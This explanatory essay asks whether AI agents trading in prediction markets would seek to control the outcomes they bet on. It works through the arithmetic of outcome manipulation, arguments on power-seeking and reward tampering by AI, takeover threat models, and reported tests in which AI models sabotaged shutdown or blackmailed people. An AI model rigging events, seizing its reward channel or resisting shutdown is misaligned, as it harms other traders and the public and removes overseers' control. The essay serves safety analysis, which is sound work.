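# Whether capable AI agents that trade in markets would try to control the outcomes they predict

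## How markets reward prediction, and what it means to control an outcome

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. The events include elections, sports results, interest-rate decisions and, since early 2026, whether Bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes. AI systems can trade these contracts, as they can shares or currencies. A market agent is an AI system that chooses trades or forecasts, and possibly other actions, to raise a profit or a score. It can do better by forecasting more accurately or by making the outcome it has bet on happen. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether highly capable market agents would turn to making outcomes happen, and about whether they would gather wealth and power to do it.

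The combined monthly volume of two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, grew from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026).

### The contract and its price

*The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, the law firm Dechert's guide to how the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) treats these products, describes a hypothetical contract that pays $1 if more than 8 inches of snow fall in New York City on March 15, 2026. If ten inches fall, a buyer who paid $0.75 collects $1 and makes $0.25, while the holder of the opposite "no" position gets nothing. If only six inches fall, the buyer loses the $0.75.

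A contract that pays $1 with probability *q* is worth *q* dollars on average. A trader who thinks the chance of heavy snow is 85% therefore expects to make ten cents on each contract she buys at $0.75, and her buying pushes the price up towards her estimate. Because everyone with an opinion can do the same, people read the price as a probability. For example, a contract on John Kerry winning the 2004 US presidential election stood at $0.39 on October 16 of that year, which people would read as a 39% chance (Hahn and Tetlock, 2006, *Information Markets*). This reading is approximate. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) show that the price exactly matches the probability only under a special assumption about how traders feel about risk, and they expect some bias otherwise.

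The profit has to come from somebody, and in his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's volume, the economist Robin Hanson points to people who trade by mistake, to insure themselves against a loss, or for other reasons unrelated to information. Better-informed traders take the other side of those trades, and anyone who finds a fact that the price does not yet reflect can profit until it does.

Ordinary financial markets reward prediction in much the same way. Someone who buys a share at $50 gains if the company turns out better than that price implied, and a buyer of orange juice futures is in part betting on the weather in the orange groves. Hanson cites a finding that the prices of those futures improved on the forecasts of the US National Weather Service. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, see no essential difference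 between prediction markets and the stock and futures markets that people have long used as predictive tools. There are practical differences, though, because investors in shares can earn a return for bearing risk, and dealers earn one for standing ready to buy and sell, without either predicting better than anyone else. A share also has no settlement day on which an outside fact fixes its value, so its owner profits from whatever price she can sell at, even if the company's performance doesn't justify it.

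### Forecasters, traders and agents with long-term objectives

A forecaster states a probability and receives a score for accuracy, often under a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score for stating one's true belief as long as the forecast does not affect the event. A forecaster who says 75% when the market price is $0.75 can score as well as anyone, but a trader with the same belief has no reason to trade. Her average profit is the gap between the true probability and the price, multiplied by the number of contracts she holds, so she can expect to make money only if the price is wrong and she trades in the right direction.

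An agent with a long-term objective, such as wealth after ten years, values each bet for what it adds to the final total. Suppose $5,000 would buy lasting influence over some class of events, and that the influence would add $1,000 to the expected profit on each bet about them. The influence would cost more than it added on a single bet, but over twenty bets it would add $20,000 to expected profit. Such an agent also has reasons to protect its capital and to pay for information that it cannot use until next year.

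The same language model could fill any of these roles. The roles differ in their objective, which is the quantity that developers or users train or instruct the model to increase, and in the actions the model can take. Even a system that can only output a number may affect events if people react to that number. Researchers call this performative prediction.

### Price, event and settlement source

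Prediction markets are usually assumed to concern events that traders can't control. Dai and colleagues list this lack of control as one of the attractions of the established contracts on elections, policy decisions and sport. Chakraborty and Das are less comfortable with the assumption, and point out that the people who know most about an event can often affect it. A congressional staffer may know better than the public how a vote will go, and may also be able to change the result.

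A trader might interfere with the snowfall contract in three ways. She could spread a false weather forecast so that other people bid the price up, and then sell to them. This is price manipulation, which misleads other traders but doesn't affect the snowfall. She could try to make it snow, but she has no way to do that. Or she could pour snow into the official gauge. The gauge is the contract's settlement source, a term for the report, sensor, price feed or vote that determines who gets the money.

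Outcome control means interfering with the event or the settlement source. It excludes price manipulation because the trader profits differently. A trader who has rigged the event or the settlement source can wait for the payout, while a price manipulator has to sell before others correct the price, or else must want the false price for some purpose outside the market. *How manipulable are prediction markets? (2025)* mentions politicians who bet on themselves, hoping to raise the market's estimate of their chances. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, draws the same boundaries between market-price, outcome and resolution manipulation, and notes that they need different remedies, since a better price index does not stop someone from bribing a participant in the event.

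An athlete can change an event that people are betting on. According to the forum essay *What are prediction markets?*, the basketball player Jontay Porter left a game early, claiming an injury, and three months later the National Basketball Association disclosed that he had left deliberately and had taken part in betting on his own performance.

The five-minute Bitcoin contract is harder to classify because its outcome is itself a price. Dai and colleagues describe traders who hold the contract and then buy or sell Bitcoin in the last seconds before the close, to push the reference price over the line that decides the bet. This is a kind of price manipulation in the Bitcoin market, but for the prediction-market contract it is outcome control, because the traders are moving the price that determines the contract's payout rather than the price of the contract.

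A trader who tampers with the settlement source, for example by putting snow in a gauge, cheats the other bettors, but one who causes the event itself to win a bet, such as a strike, a bankruptcy or a power cut, harms people who never heard of the market.

### When control pays

Suppose a trader buys 10,000 contracts at $0.40 each, $4,000 in all, and each pays $1 if an event happens. The price matches the event's 40% chance, so the contracts pay out $4,000 on average and her expected profit is zero. Now suppose she could raise the chance to 70% with $1,000 of effort. The average payout would rise by $3,000 to $7,000, leaving an expected profit of $2,000 after the cost of the effort. She would still be taking a risk, with a 70% chance of gaining $5,000 and a 30% chance of losing $5,000.

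To get the general condition, write *N* for the number of contracts, *p* for the price she paid, *q* for the chance of the event if she does nothing, Δ for the change she can make to that chance, and *K* for what the change costs her. Then:

- expected profit if she does nothing: *N*(*q* − *p*)
- expected profit if she acts: *N*(*q* + Δ − *p*) − *K*
- the difference: *N*Δ − *K*

Controlling the outcome pays when the number of contracts the trader holds (*N*) times the change in probability (Δ) is greater than the cost (*K*). If Δ = 0.30 and *K* = $1,000, she needs more than 3,333 contracts.

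A trader's incentive to interfere does not depend on the price she paid or the original chance of the event. A trader who bought for honest reasons, or who overpaid, has the same incentive as one who planned to interfere from the start. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove a version of this for employees who bet on whether a company project will finish on time. In their model, a trader works for the project's success if and only if she has a net bet on success, and those who have bet on failure work against it. These opposing efforts usually cancel only in part, and the effort that cancels is wasted.

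Per contract, influence and knowledge are worth the same to a trader. Suppose she buys 10,000 contracts at $0.40, each paying $1 if an event happens. If she alone has discovered that the event's true chance is 0.70, her expected profit is $3,000. She gains the same amount if the true chance is 0.40 and she raises it to 0.70. Nechepurenko's formulas for informed trading and for outcome manipulation both multiply position size by a difference in probability. However, research pays only where the market has made a mistake, while control can pay even when prices are perfectly accurate.

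Other traders may anticipate her effort and push the price up to $0.70 before she buys. In that case, 10,000 contracts cost her $7,000 and return $7,000 on average if she makes the effort, so she expects to lose the $1,000 she spends on it. Yet once she owns the contracts, she still gains by making the effort, because the $7,000 is already spent and the effort raises her expected payout by more than $1,000. The condition *N*Δ > *K* therefore determines whether a trader gains from acting on a position she already holds, but whether the position is worth building also depends on the price.

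The example also leaves out price impact (how far her own orders would move the price against her) and punishment. Nechepurenko subtracts both from the gain. A one-in-ten chance of a $20,000 fine, for instance, would cost her $2,000 on average and wipe out her net profit.

Borrowing, by contrast, can make control worthwhile. With $800 of her own money, she can buy 2,000 contracts at $0.40, and controlling the outcome is worth $600 to her, which is less than it costs. If she borrows another $800, she can hold 4,000 contracts, and the same effort is worth $1,200, which is more than it costs, leaving interest aside. Nechepurenko shows that this result holds in general when the costs of interference are fixed, but that it can reverse if the risk of detection or the price impact grows fast enough with the size of the position.

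The trader's interests outside the market count too. Hanson imagines an employee whose professional reputation will gain $200 if a project finishes on time. He pays $50 for a contract that returns $100 if the project is late. He has bet on failure but has no reason to sabotage the project, because he is still $100 better off if it succeeds. So *N* should stand for everything the trader gains or loses from the event, in the market and outside it.

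Much depends on how easily someone can change the probability of the outcome. A bettor with a few thousand contracts won't swing a national election, but a referee can settle some bets with a single call. JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* reports that CFTC staff have warned that contracts may be at higher risk of manipulation when they depend on the actions of one person or a small group.

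### Three claims of different strength

"Market agents would try to control outcomes" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that such agents would sometimes influence the events they bet on. This is true if *N*Δ exceeds *K* in some bets and some system notices this, has the means to act, and isn't held back by its training or instructions. One well-documented case would be enough to establish it.

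A stronger claim is that market agents would seek control systematically. They would look for events they can influence, buy contracts with a plan to interfere, and continue when the market or the rules change. A single incident does not show this. The arithmetic above doesn't either, because it shows only that control can be rewarded, not that a system trained in a particular way would pursue the reward. A pattern across many markets, including ones where honest forecasting pays just as well, would be better evidence.

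The most alarming claim is that these agents would gather enough wealth and power to endanger people at large. Showing that they systematically control outcomes would not establish this. Among roughly 243,000 wallets (accounts on the public ledger) that traded the five-minute Bitcoin contract, Dai and colleagues identify 821 as likely manipulators. These wallets took $8.2 million over two months in the rounds the study classes as manipulated and broke even in the rest. The researchers identified them by their profits because nobody could observe intent. If they are right, these traders routinely controlled outcomes and made about $10,000 per wallet, mostly at the expense of small bettors. Wealth would not prove control either, because an agent could grow rich by forecasting honestly and better than everyone else. The claim about danger needs separate evidence on how much money one very good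 trader could make, whether that money buys influence over events that matter to the public, and whether rivals, exchanges and governments would fail to stop it.

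## The case that capable market agents would seek control

The argument that a capable market agent would seek control does not require the agent to be malicious, or to value power for its own sake. It requires only a system that is good at raising a number, in a world where honest forecasting is one of several ways to raise it. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. The agent chooses among all the actions open to it, including actions other than trades, by their expected effect on its objective.
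2. It can model how its own actions change the events it bets on.
3. Beyond some point, a dollar spent on influencing events adds more to the objective than a dollar spent on forecasting them.
4. Money and access (accounts, contacts, permission to run code on other people's machines) widen the range of events it can influence.
5. People who could switch it off, seize its funds or change its objective lower its expected score, so it gains by weakening their ability to do so.

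An agent for which all five hold would influence outcomes whenever that paid, build up the means to influence more of them, and resist anyone who tried to stop it. The weaker claims need less:

| Premise | Control on occasion | Systematic control | Danger to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses by expected effect | In at least one case | As a stable habit | As a stable habit, over long plans |
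| Models its own influence | For one event | Across many events | For events that matter to the public |
| Influence becomes cheaper than forecasting | Not needed if it can afford both | Needed | Needed |
| Money and access widen influence | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| People who can stop it are obstacles | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Even all five premises describe only what the agent would try to do. Whether it would succeed depends on rivals, exchanges and governments.

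Controlling an unlikely event earns more than predicting it perfectly. Take a $1 contract whose price *p* matches the event's true probability and is at most $0.50. A forecaster who knew the result in advance would buy "yes" if the event was going to happen, earning 1 − *p* with probability *p*, and would otherwise buy "no" and earn *p*. Her average gain would be 2*p*(1 − *p*) per contract. An agent that could make the event happen would buy "yes" and earn 1 − *p* every time, which is 1/(2*p*) times as much. At even odds, both earn 50 cents per contract. When the contract's price is 5 cents, perfect foresight earns 9.5 cents on average and perfect control earns 95 cents.

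The profit from forecasting is therefore limited, and on unlikely events even the maximum is far below what an agent could make by controlling the outcome. Real forecasters earn much less than this maximum because nobody knows the results in advance. However, the comparison leaves out what control costs, and most unlikely events are unlikely because they are hard to bring about.

### Drives and instrumental goals

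The premises about resources and obstacles go back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess-playing robot that picks whatever action leads to the most expected wins. The robot can't win games once it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to get money, which would buy chess books and tutors, and nothing in its goal counts against robbing a bank. Omohundro calls tendencies like these drives, and groups them into self-protection, acquiring resources, using resources efficiently, and self-improvement. He expects a system to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts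 them. That exception matters for trading systems because developers can train and instruct a model not to break the law.

An agent whose objective is wealth has a more direct reason to seek resources than the chess robot in Omohundro's example. The robot has to work out that money is useful, while the agent is already scored on money and also trades with it. An agent scored only on the accuracy of each forecast has no such direct reason to want money.

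Omohundro's account of efficiency also bears on the premise about cost. Under his resource balance principle, a rational system shifts resources to whichever part adds most to its objective, until an extra unit adds the same in every part. Suppose a market agent spends $10,000 on forecasting and nothing on influence. If the last $100 spent on forecasting added $110 to expected profit, and the first $100 spent on influence would add $300, the agent would move money into influence until the two returns were equal. Omohundro applied the principle to things like hardware, memory and computation, so extending it to forecasting and influence is a small inference.

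The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012, in a passage that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) quotes. Some things would help agents with many different goals in many different situations, so he expected a broad range of intelligent agents to pursue them. Writers call these instrumental goals because an agent seeks them for the sake of something else. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* entry adds the caveat that one can predict that an agent will pursue such goals, but not which actions it will take to reach them.

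Bostrom's thesis predicts that a market agent would want capital, access and continued operation. It doesn't predict that the agent would push the price of Bitcoin past a threshold in the last seconds of a five-minute contract, because the agent could also get capital by forecasting better. Controlling outcomes is useful mainly to agents that hold bets, so it isn't a goal that nearly every agent would share. The case for outcome control depends on the expected profit from individual bets, and the thesis supports only the premises about resources and obstacles.

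### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues sought a mathematical proof, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally. They used a standard model of decision-making called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

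They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. To measure it, they average over many possible reward functions *R*:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect starting from state *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for starting there, and the factor in front stops power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, suppose the reward of each state is drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets a single draw, which averages 1/2, so the dead end has a power of 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there can choose the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3, so its starting state has a power of 2/3.

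The central proof relies on symmetry. An agent reaches a fork where the futures on the right include a copy of every future on the left, plus some extra ones. For any reward function that makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes going right better. So among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour right as favour left. The researchers mean this when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

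"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also proves that, when agents maximise average reward over unlimited time, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of possible final conditions. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so these policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

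The closest equivalent in trading is bankruptcy, because an agent with no capital and no credit can't place another bet, while a solvent one still has options. The theorems suggest, unsurprisingly, that the best policy for most long-run objectives avoids going broke, but they don't show that it involves tampering with a snow gauge.

The theorems concern optimal policies in finite models. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems rarely act optimally and that agents can observe only part of the situation in most real tasks, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter on extending the theory to learned policies. The statement closest to the worry about markets is a conjecture in the 2019 paper that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate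 resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

A result about most reward functions is also hard to apply to a market agent. The count gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but developers choose objectives deliberately, as the researchers point out. A market agent is meant to pursue a specific objective, such as profit or accuracy, and one has to examine that objective to learn whether it gives the agent a reason to influence events.

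### Agents that interfere with their own reward

Another line of work starts from how an agent learns its goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) credits the computer scientist Marcus Hutter with raising the concern, in 2005, that an advanced AI might manipulate or threaten the people who give it rewards. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) turned this into a formal argument. If people send an agent a large reward whenever something in the world satisfies them, the agent could conclude that its goal is to bring about what satisfies them, or that its goal is to receive the reward. Both fit everything it has observed, and no later observation can refute the idea that the reward itself is the goal. The agent therefore has a reason to take over whatever delivers the reward.

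In a prediction market, the event and the settlement source are likewise distinct. Every payout on a snowfall contract fits both the hypothesis that heavy snow pays and the hypothesis that a high gauge reading pays. An agent that adopted the second hypothesis would be right, because the exchange does pay on the reading. The file in which the developer's software records the agent's profit is a further target.

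Cohen spells out the paper's six assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35%*. How well they fit a trading system depends on the kind of system.

- **The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment.** A model that only extrapolates price series isn't. An agent built on a language model, which can read the news and the exchange's rulebook, could plausibly work out how contracts settle and who decides.
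- **It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.** Traders do this when they place a small order to see how the price responds. Cohen thinks some advanced agents might not fit the assumption, for instance if developers hold them close to imitating people.
- **It has no large built-in bias towards the intended goal and against the goal of receiving reward.** Cohen accepts that an agent that has only ever seen chess boards would probably have this bias, since "win at chess" is the simpler hypothesis. A model that sees nothing except prices is in a similar position. An agent that logs in to an exchange and knows about the computers and people behind it is not.
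- **It can test the two hypotheses against each other cheaply.** A short horizon makes this doubtful, because an experiment then uses up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. A bot scored separately on each five-minute round has less reason to experiment than an agent scored on its wealth after ten years, and a model that has stopped learning can't experiment at all.
- **If nobody can find a theoretical argument that a feat is impossible, an agent with enough kinds of action can probably achieve it.** A system that can only submit small orders has few kinds of action, although where a contract settles on a price, orders may be enough. An agent with email, a web browser and a budget has many more.
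- **A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.** Beating other traders is much easier than beating exchanges and governments. Cohen has the harder contest in mind, since he defines dangerously advanced AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. He doesn't expect merely human-level systems to be an existential threat, except by helping to build more advanced ones.

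A long-running language-model agent with broad access therefore fits most of the assumptions better than a conventional trading algorithm. Whether any trading system is capable enough, in Cohen's sense, to meet the last assumption is a separate question.

Critics of the essay dispute that such an agent would pursue reward at all. One commenter compares it to a monk who understands that narcotics would feel intensely rewarding but declines them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen responds by imagining an agent that repeatedly has to play unfamiliar video games. To play well, it has to learn from its score which actions raise it and then take them, which amounts to pursuing the score deliberately. This reply fits trading better than many other tasks, because strategies stop working as markets change, and a system that keeps adapting has to learn from its recent profits what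 works now. The reply is weaker for a model that developers train once and then freeze.

The same commenter could follow the argument as far as agents interfering with their rewards, but did not see how the paper's conclusion that this would be catastrophic for people followed without more assumptions. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) gives a version of the missing step, in which an agent that took over the world and neutralised everyone who threatened it could keep its reward at the maximum from then on. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the 2022 paper, also describes competition for resources, in which a sufficiently advanced agent outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none to grow food.

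The incentive also depends on how developers build the agent. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that, under a formal assumption, eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward. The agent then has no incentive to shape that world.

Ordinary outcome control requires much less than this. If developers reward an agent for profit and the exchange pays out on a rigged contract, the profit is real and the developers' records are correct. The agent can earn its reward without confusing it with what it stands for or taking over the reward channel. Cohen argues that his six assumptions are together enough to produce more extreme behaviour, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward and disables the people who could stop it, but he doesn't claim that they are the only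 route to danger. In the follow-up essay, he adds that an advanced AI to which the argument doesn't apply could still be a threat, for instance if flawed optimisation left it with a power-seeking policy that wasn't the best one for its objective.

### The Bank of England's version

Central bankers have applied part of the argument to financial markets. In her October 2024 speech *Engaging with the machine*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that a trading model with the objective of making money could learn to amplify a shock to market prices or to collude with another model (Breeden, 2024). In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system as a whole, went a little further. It wrote in *Financial Stability in Focus* (Bank of England, 2025) that models "might learn that stress events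 increase their opportunity to make profit" and might act to make those events more likely.

An invented example shows how this could pay. An investment fund has borrowed heavily to buy bonds, and its lenders will force it to sell if the price drops by 5%. A trading model owns contracts that pay out if bond prices fall by 8%. It sells bonds quickly enough to push the price down by 5%, and loses $2 million on those sales. The fund then has to sell as well, the price falls by another 4%, and the contracts pay $6 million. The model gains $4 million, less what it paid for the contracts.

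The committee's warning was a scenario of what might happen if firms let advanced trading models act with more autonomy. The committee did not report finding a model that behaved this way, and it wrote in the same report that autonomous AI trading models "do not yet appear to be in widespread production". Trading firms were experimenting with them in April 2025, but firms that had put neural networks to use mostly ran them within fixed rules and with a person involved. This was partly because an autonomous trader needs far more good data than a model that only predicts prices, and may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those in its training. In a survey the committee cites, firms described only 2% of their AI uses across UK financial services as fully autonomous.

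The committee warned that if firms do deploy such models, manipulation could emerge without a human manager intending it or knowing about it, partly because people find it hard to explain what these models do. Breeden suggested using stress tests, in which regulators simulate a crisis, to check whether anything in a model's objective would lead it to amplify shocks.

Both warnings rely on the argument's early premises, that a model pursues profit and learns how its actions affect the market. They are about unstable markets, and neither assumes that an agent gathers power over people or resists being switched off.

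In the economics paper *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite a proposed instruction for an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This instruction specifies a profit and leaves the methods open, as the argument assumes. However, Hadfield and Koh also stress that nobody can be sure what goals an agent has learned in training. That uncertainty weakens the premise that a market agent chooses actions by their expected effect on its assigned objective, but it doesn't imply that an agent with other goals would be safer.

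They also cite tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. So trained systems have sometimes acted as though the people in charge of them were obstacles. The tests are evidence about AI models in general, but a trading agent with a different objective and narrower access might behave differently.

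The case that agents would seek occasional or systematic control has the strongest support from work on markets. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, traders work for or against a project according to their bets, and replacing them with AI agents changes little in the mathematics. The case that such agents would endanger the public relies much more on inference. Its premises about resources and obstacles come from a hypothetical chess robot, abstract models of optimal choice and an idealised reward-learner. Applying them to a market agent requires assuming that training produces something close enough to a long-range planner, and that the money it makes would buy influence well beyond the events it trades.

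## The case that everything depends on the objective

A system can be very good at predicting events and still gain nothing by changing them. Several researchers therefore attribute the danger of interference to particular objectives rather than to prediction itself. If they are right, developers can avoid much of the incentive to interfere through their choice of what to reward, and people can still use the system's forecasts.

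### A test for control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for an incentive to control outcomes before anyone builds the system. The method uses a diagram of the system's decision, the relevant parts of the world, and the system's utility, which is the quantity it maximises. Arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The system can have a control incentive on a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to its utility.

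A system has a control incentive on a variable only if the variable affects its utility and the system can affect the variable. A trader who has bet on heavy snow would profit from more of it, but her decisions can't affect the weather, so she has no control incentive on the snowfall. She does have one on the reading of the official gauge if she can alter it, because the exchange pays out on the reading.

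The exact definition imagines changing one variable and nothing else. Write *U* for the utility, *X* for the variable and *d* for a decision the system could take. There is a control incentive on *X* if, under every optimal policy, some *d* gives:

expected *U* when only *X* changes, to what *d* would make it ≠ expected *U* when nothing changes

Suppose tampering would raise the chance of a high enough gauge reading from 40% to 70%. That change alone would raise the trader's expected payout, so by definition she has a control incentive over the gauge. The definition doesn't count the drawbacks of tampering, so she can have this incentive even when tampering isn't worthwhile overall.

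The diagram is less precise than the definition. Without a path, no choice of numbers can create a control incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive exists for at least some numbers. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram has to know what causes what.

Changing the objective can remove a path by which a system gains from influencing people. The paper's example is a system that picks posts to get clicks. The posts change users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system could gain by stirring up emotions that make users easier to predict. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, changing their opinions no longer affects the reward, but finding posts they would like still increases it. This works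 only if the separate model leaves out the effect of earlier posts.

### Four systems compared

The same test gives different results for four systems that might all use the same language model.

| System | Path through the event | How far ahead it must look |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to past data | None | Not at all |
| Forecaster scored on live questions, one at a time | Forecast → people's reactions → event → score | Until the question settles |
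| Trader paid on each closed position | Trade or other action → event or settlement source → profit | Until the position closes |
| Agent that maximises wealth over years | The trader's path, and also action → money, access or rules → later bets → final wealth | Years |

A model fitted to past elections can't change who won them. People may read its forecast of the next election and change how they vote, but its training score doesn't include that election. The model can therefore influence events without any incentive to do so. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the example of the Federal Reserve predicting a recession, after which firms build fewer factories and a recession becomes more likely. An equally trusted model that made the same forecast would have the same effect.

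When a forecaster is scored on live questions, people's reactions to its forecasts can affect its score. In the summer of 2014, one forecast projected 1.4 million cases of Ebola by early 2015 if nobody stepped up the response. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* says the forecast helped bring about the international response that avoided this outcome. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, calls such a forecast self-refuting. A forecaster scored on the final number of cases would have done badly by publishing it, and could have scored better with a less alarming figure that prompted a weaker response.

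This forecaster needs to look only a few months ahead, and gains nothing from making later questions easier. But if developers score it on its average accuracy over many questions, a forecast that makes people's behaviour more regular could raise its score on all the questions that follow.

A trader rewarded for its profit on each closed position can also gain by moving the price, since it can push a price up and then sell. It can do harm even with a short horizon, because on a five-minute Bitcoin contract it has to look only five minutes ahead to gain from moving the reference price. But unlike an agent that plans many such bets, it has no reason to buy lasting influence that costs more than it adds to its profit on a single position.

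Only the agent that maximises wealth over years gains from building up capital and contacts, or from weakening people who could freeze its account next year. The danger argument's premises about resources and obstacles therefore fit this agent much better than they fit the other three systems.

The claim that everything depends on the objective is still too strong, because an agent can control an outcome only if the actions available to it can affect that outcome. A wealth-maximising agent that can only place small orders has no way to affect the snow gauge.

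### The Predict-O-Matic and a reply

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine designed to make accurate predictions. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* recounts how the machine ends up interfering with the world in ways nobody intended. People act on its forecasts, so stocks rise when it predicts they will. It also predicts more accurately if the world becomes more regular. Demski calls George Orwell's image of permanent tyranny, a boot stamping on a human face, "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

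The story also describes a prediction market with the opposite problem. Anyone who can cause an upset, whether by assassinating someone, ruining a company or flooding the streets with jelly beans, has a reason to bet on it first. This supports the view that the objective matters, because a forecaster scored on accuracy does best when events are almost certain, while a trader gains most by causing an event that the market priced as unlikely.

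In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a reply to the story, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that a predictor need not treat its own output as an action. Its data may include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts people follow, but it would model that machine like any other object. Maxwell contrasts this with a stock analyst who thinks that Acme Corp's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell and so make the forecast wrong, and he looks instead for a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Maxwell doesn't expect a system built only to predict to take the extra steps of checking for reactions and searching for a fixed point, so it would publish its first forecast and be wrong.

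One commenter, evhub, objected that training favours simple models. Evhub argued that if a model has enough data about itself, using the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself is simpler than storing the information twice. Maxwell disagreed, arguing that a model learns about its own workings only if its data contain that information.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced the dispute to how developers train the machine. He agreed with Maxwell about training on a fixed set of past outcomes, which the machine's forecasts can't affect. But he argued that if developers let it forecast the future and adjust it according to what happens, they favour versions whose forecasts come true, including those that cause the outcomes they forecast. Maxwell conceded this for systems trained by reward and explained that he had been thinking of learning from fixed data. Their positions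 match the table's first two rows.

Maxwell had also offered a prize for an account of how even his kind of predictor could go wrong. Bunthut won by showing that a crude belief about its own forecasts could be enough. Suppose the machine believes that it always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. When it has to predict an event that depends on its own forecast, it works out which forecast that would be and gives it, which makes the belief true. This can happen even if the machine doesn't want paperclips and never simulates itself in detail.

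### Drifting into self-fulfilling forecasts

Retraining can lead a forecaster to a fixed point even if it never looks for one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, invented a set of companies whose profits depend partly on what a forecaster publishes about them:

actual profit = 0.7 × profit without a forecast + 0.6 × published forecast

A company might make a profit of 6 without a forecast. If a forecaster publishes 6, investors and customers react and the company makes 7.8. Developers could then retrain the forecaster on each new result, a step that goes beyond what Armstrong and O'Rourke did. It would next publish 7.8, and the company would make 8.88. A forecast of 8.88 would lead to a profit of about 9.5. Forecasts and profits would keep rising towards 10.5, where they agree. The forecaster fits only past data at each step and has no incentive to influence anything,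 yet its forecasts would eventually raise the company's profit by three-quarters.

Drift can also decide which of two outcomes becomes normal. In a comment on John_Maxwell's essay, Vanessa Kosoy describes a predictor that names either A or B each round, in proportion to how likely it thinks they are. If it names A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1%. If it names B, B always happens. The predictor doesn't know that its answers matter and assumes that A has some fixed probability. Write *f* for the share of rounds in which it names B. The share of rounds in which B happens is then:

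*f* + 0.01(1 − *f*)

This is larger than *f* unless *f* is already 1, so a difference of one percentage point in how reliably the two forecasts fulfil themselves is enough to make the predictor keep raising its estimate of B until it names only B. If it starts at 50% and developers retrain it each time on a large batch of new outcomes, it names B 90% of the time after about 160 rounds.

A forecaster can form a feedback loop with the people who use it. Demski, replying to Maxwell, imagines a user who often asks the machine what he will do and then tends to do it. His behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next forecasts influence him more strongly. In a follow-up essay, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell adds that two predictors without models of themselves could move each other towards a fixed point if each sees the other's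 forecasts. Trading bots that read one another's prices are in a similar position.

Accuracy alone doesn't favour a harmless fixed point over a harmful one. *Real-Life Examples* quotes an analysis of election forecasts which shows that a pollster can always find a forecast that leaves the winner unchanged and that the vote will confirm. There may also be forecasts that make the other candidate win and are still confirmed by the vote, and these would look just as good on a record of accuracy.

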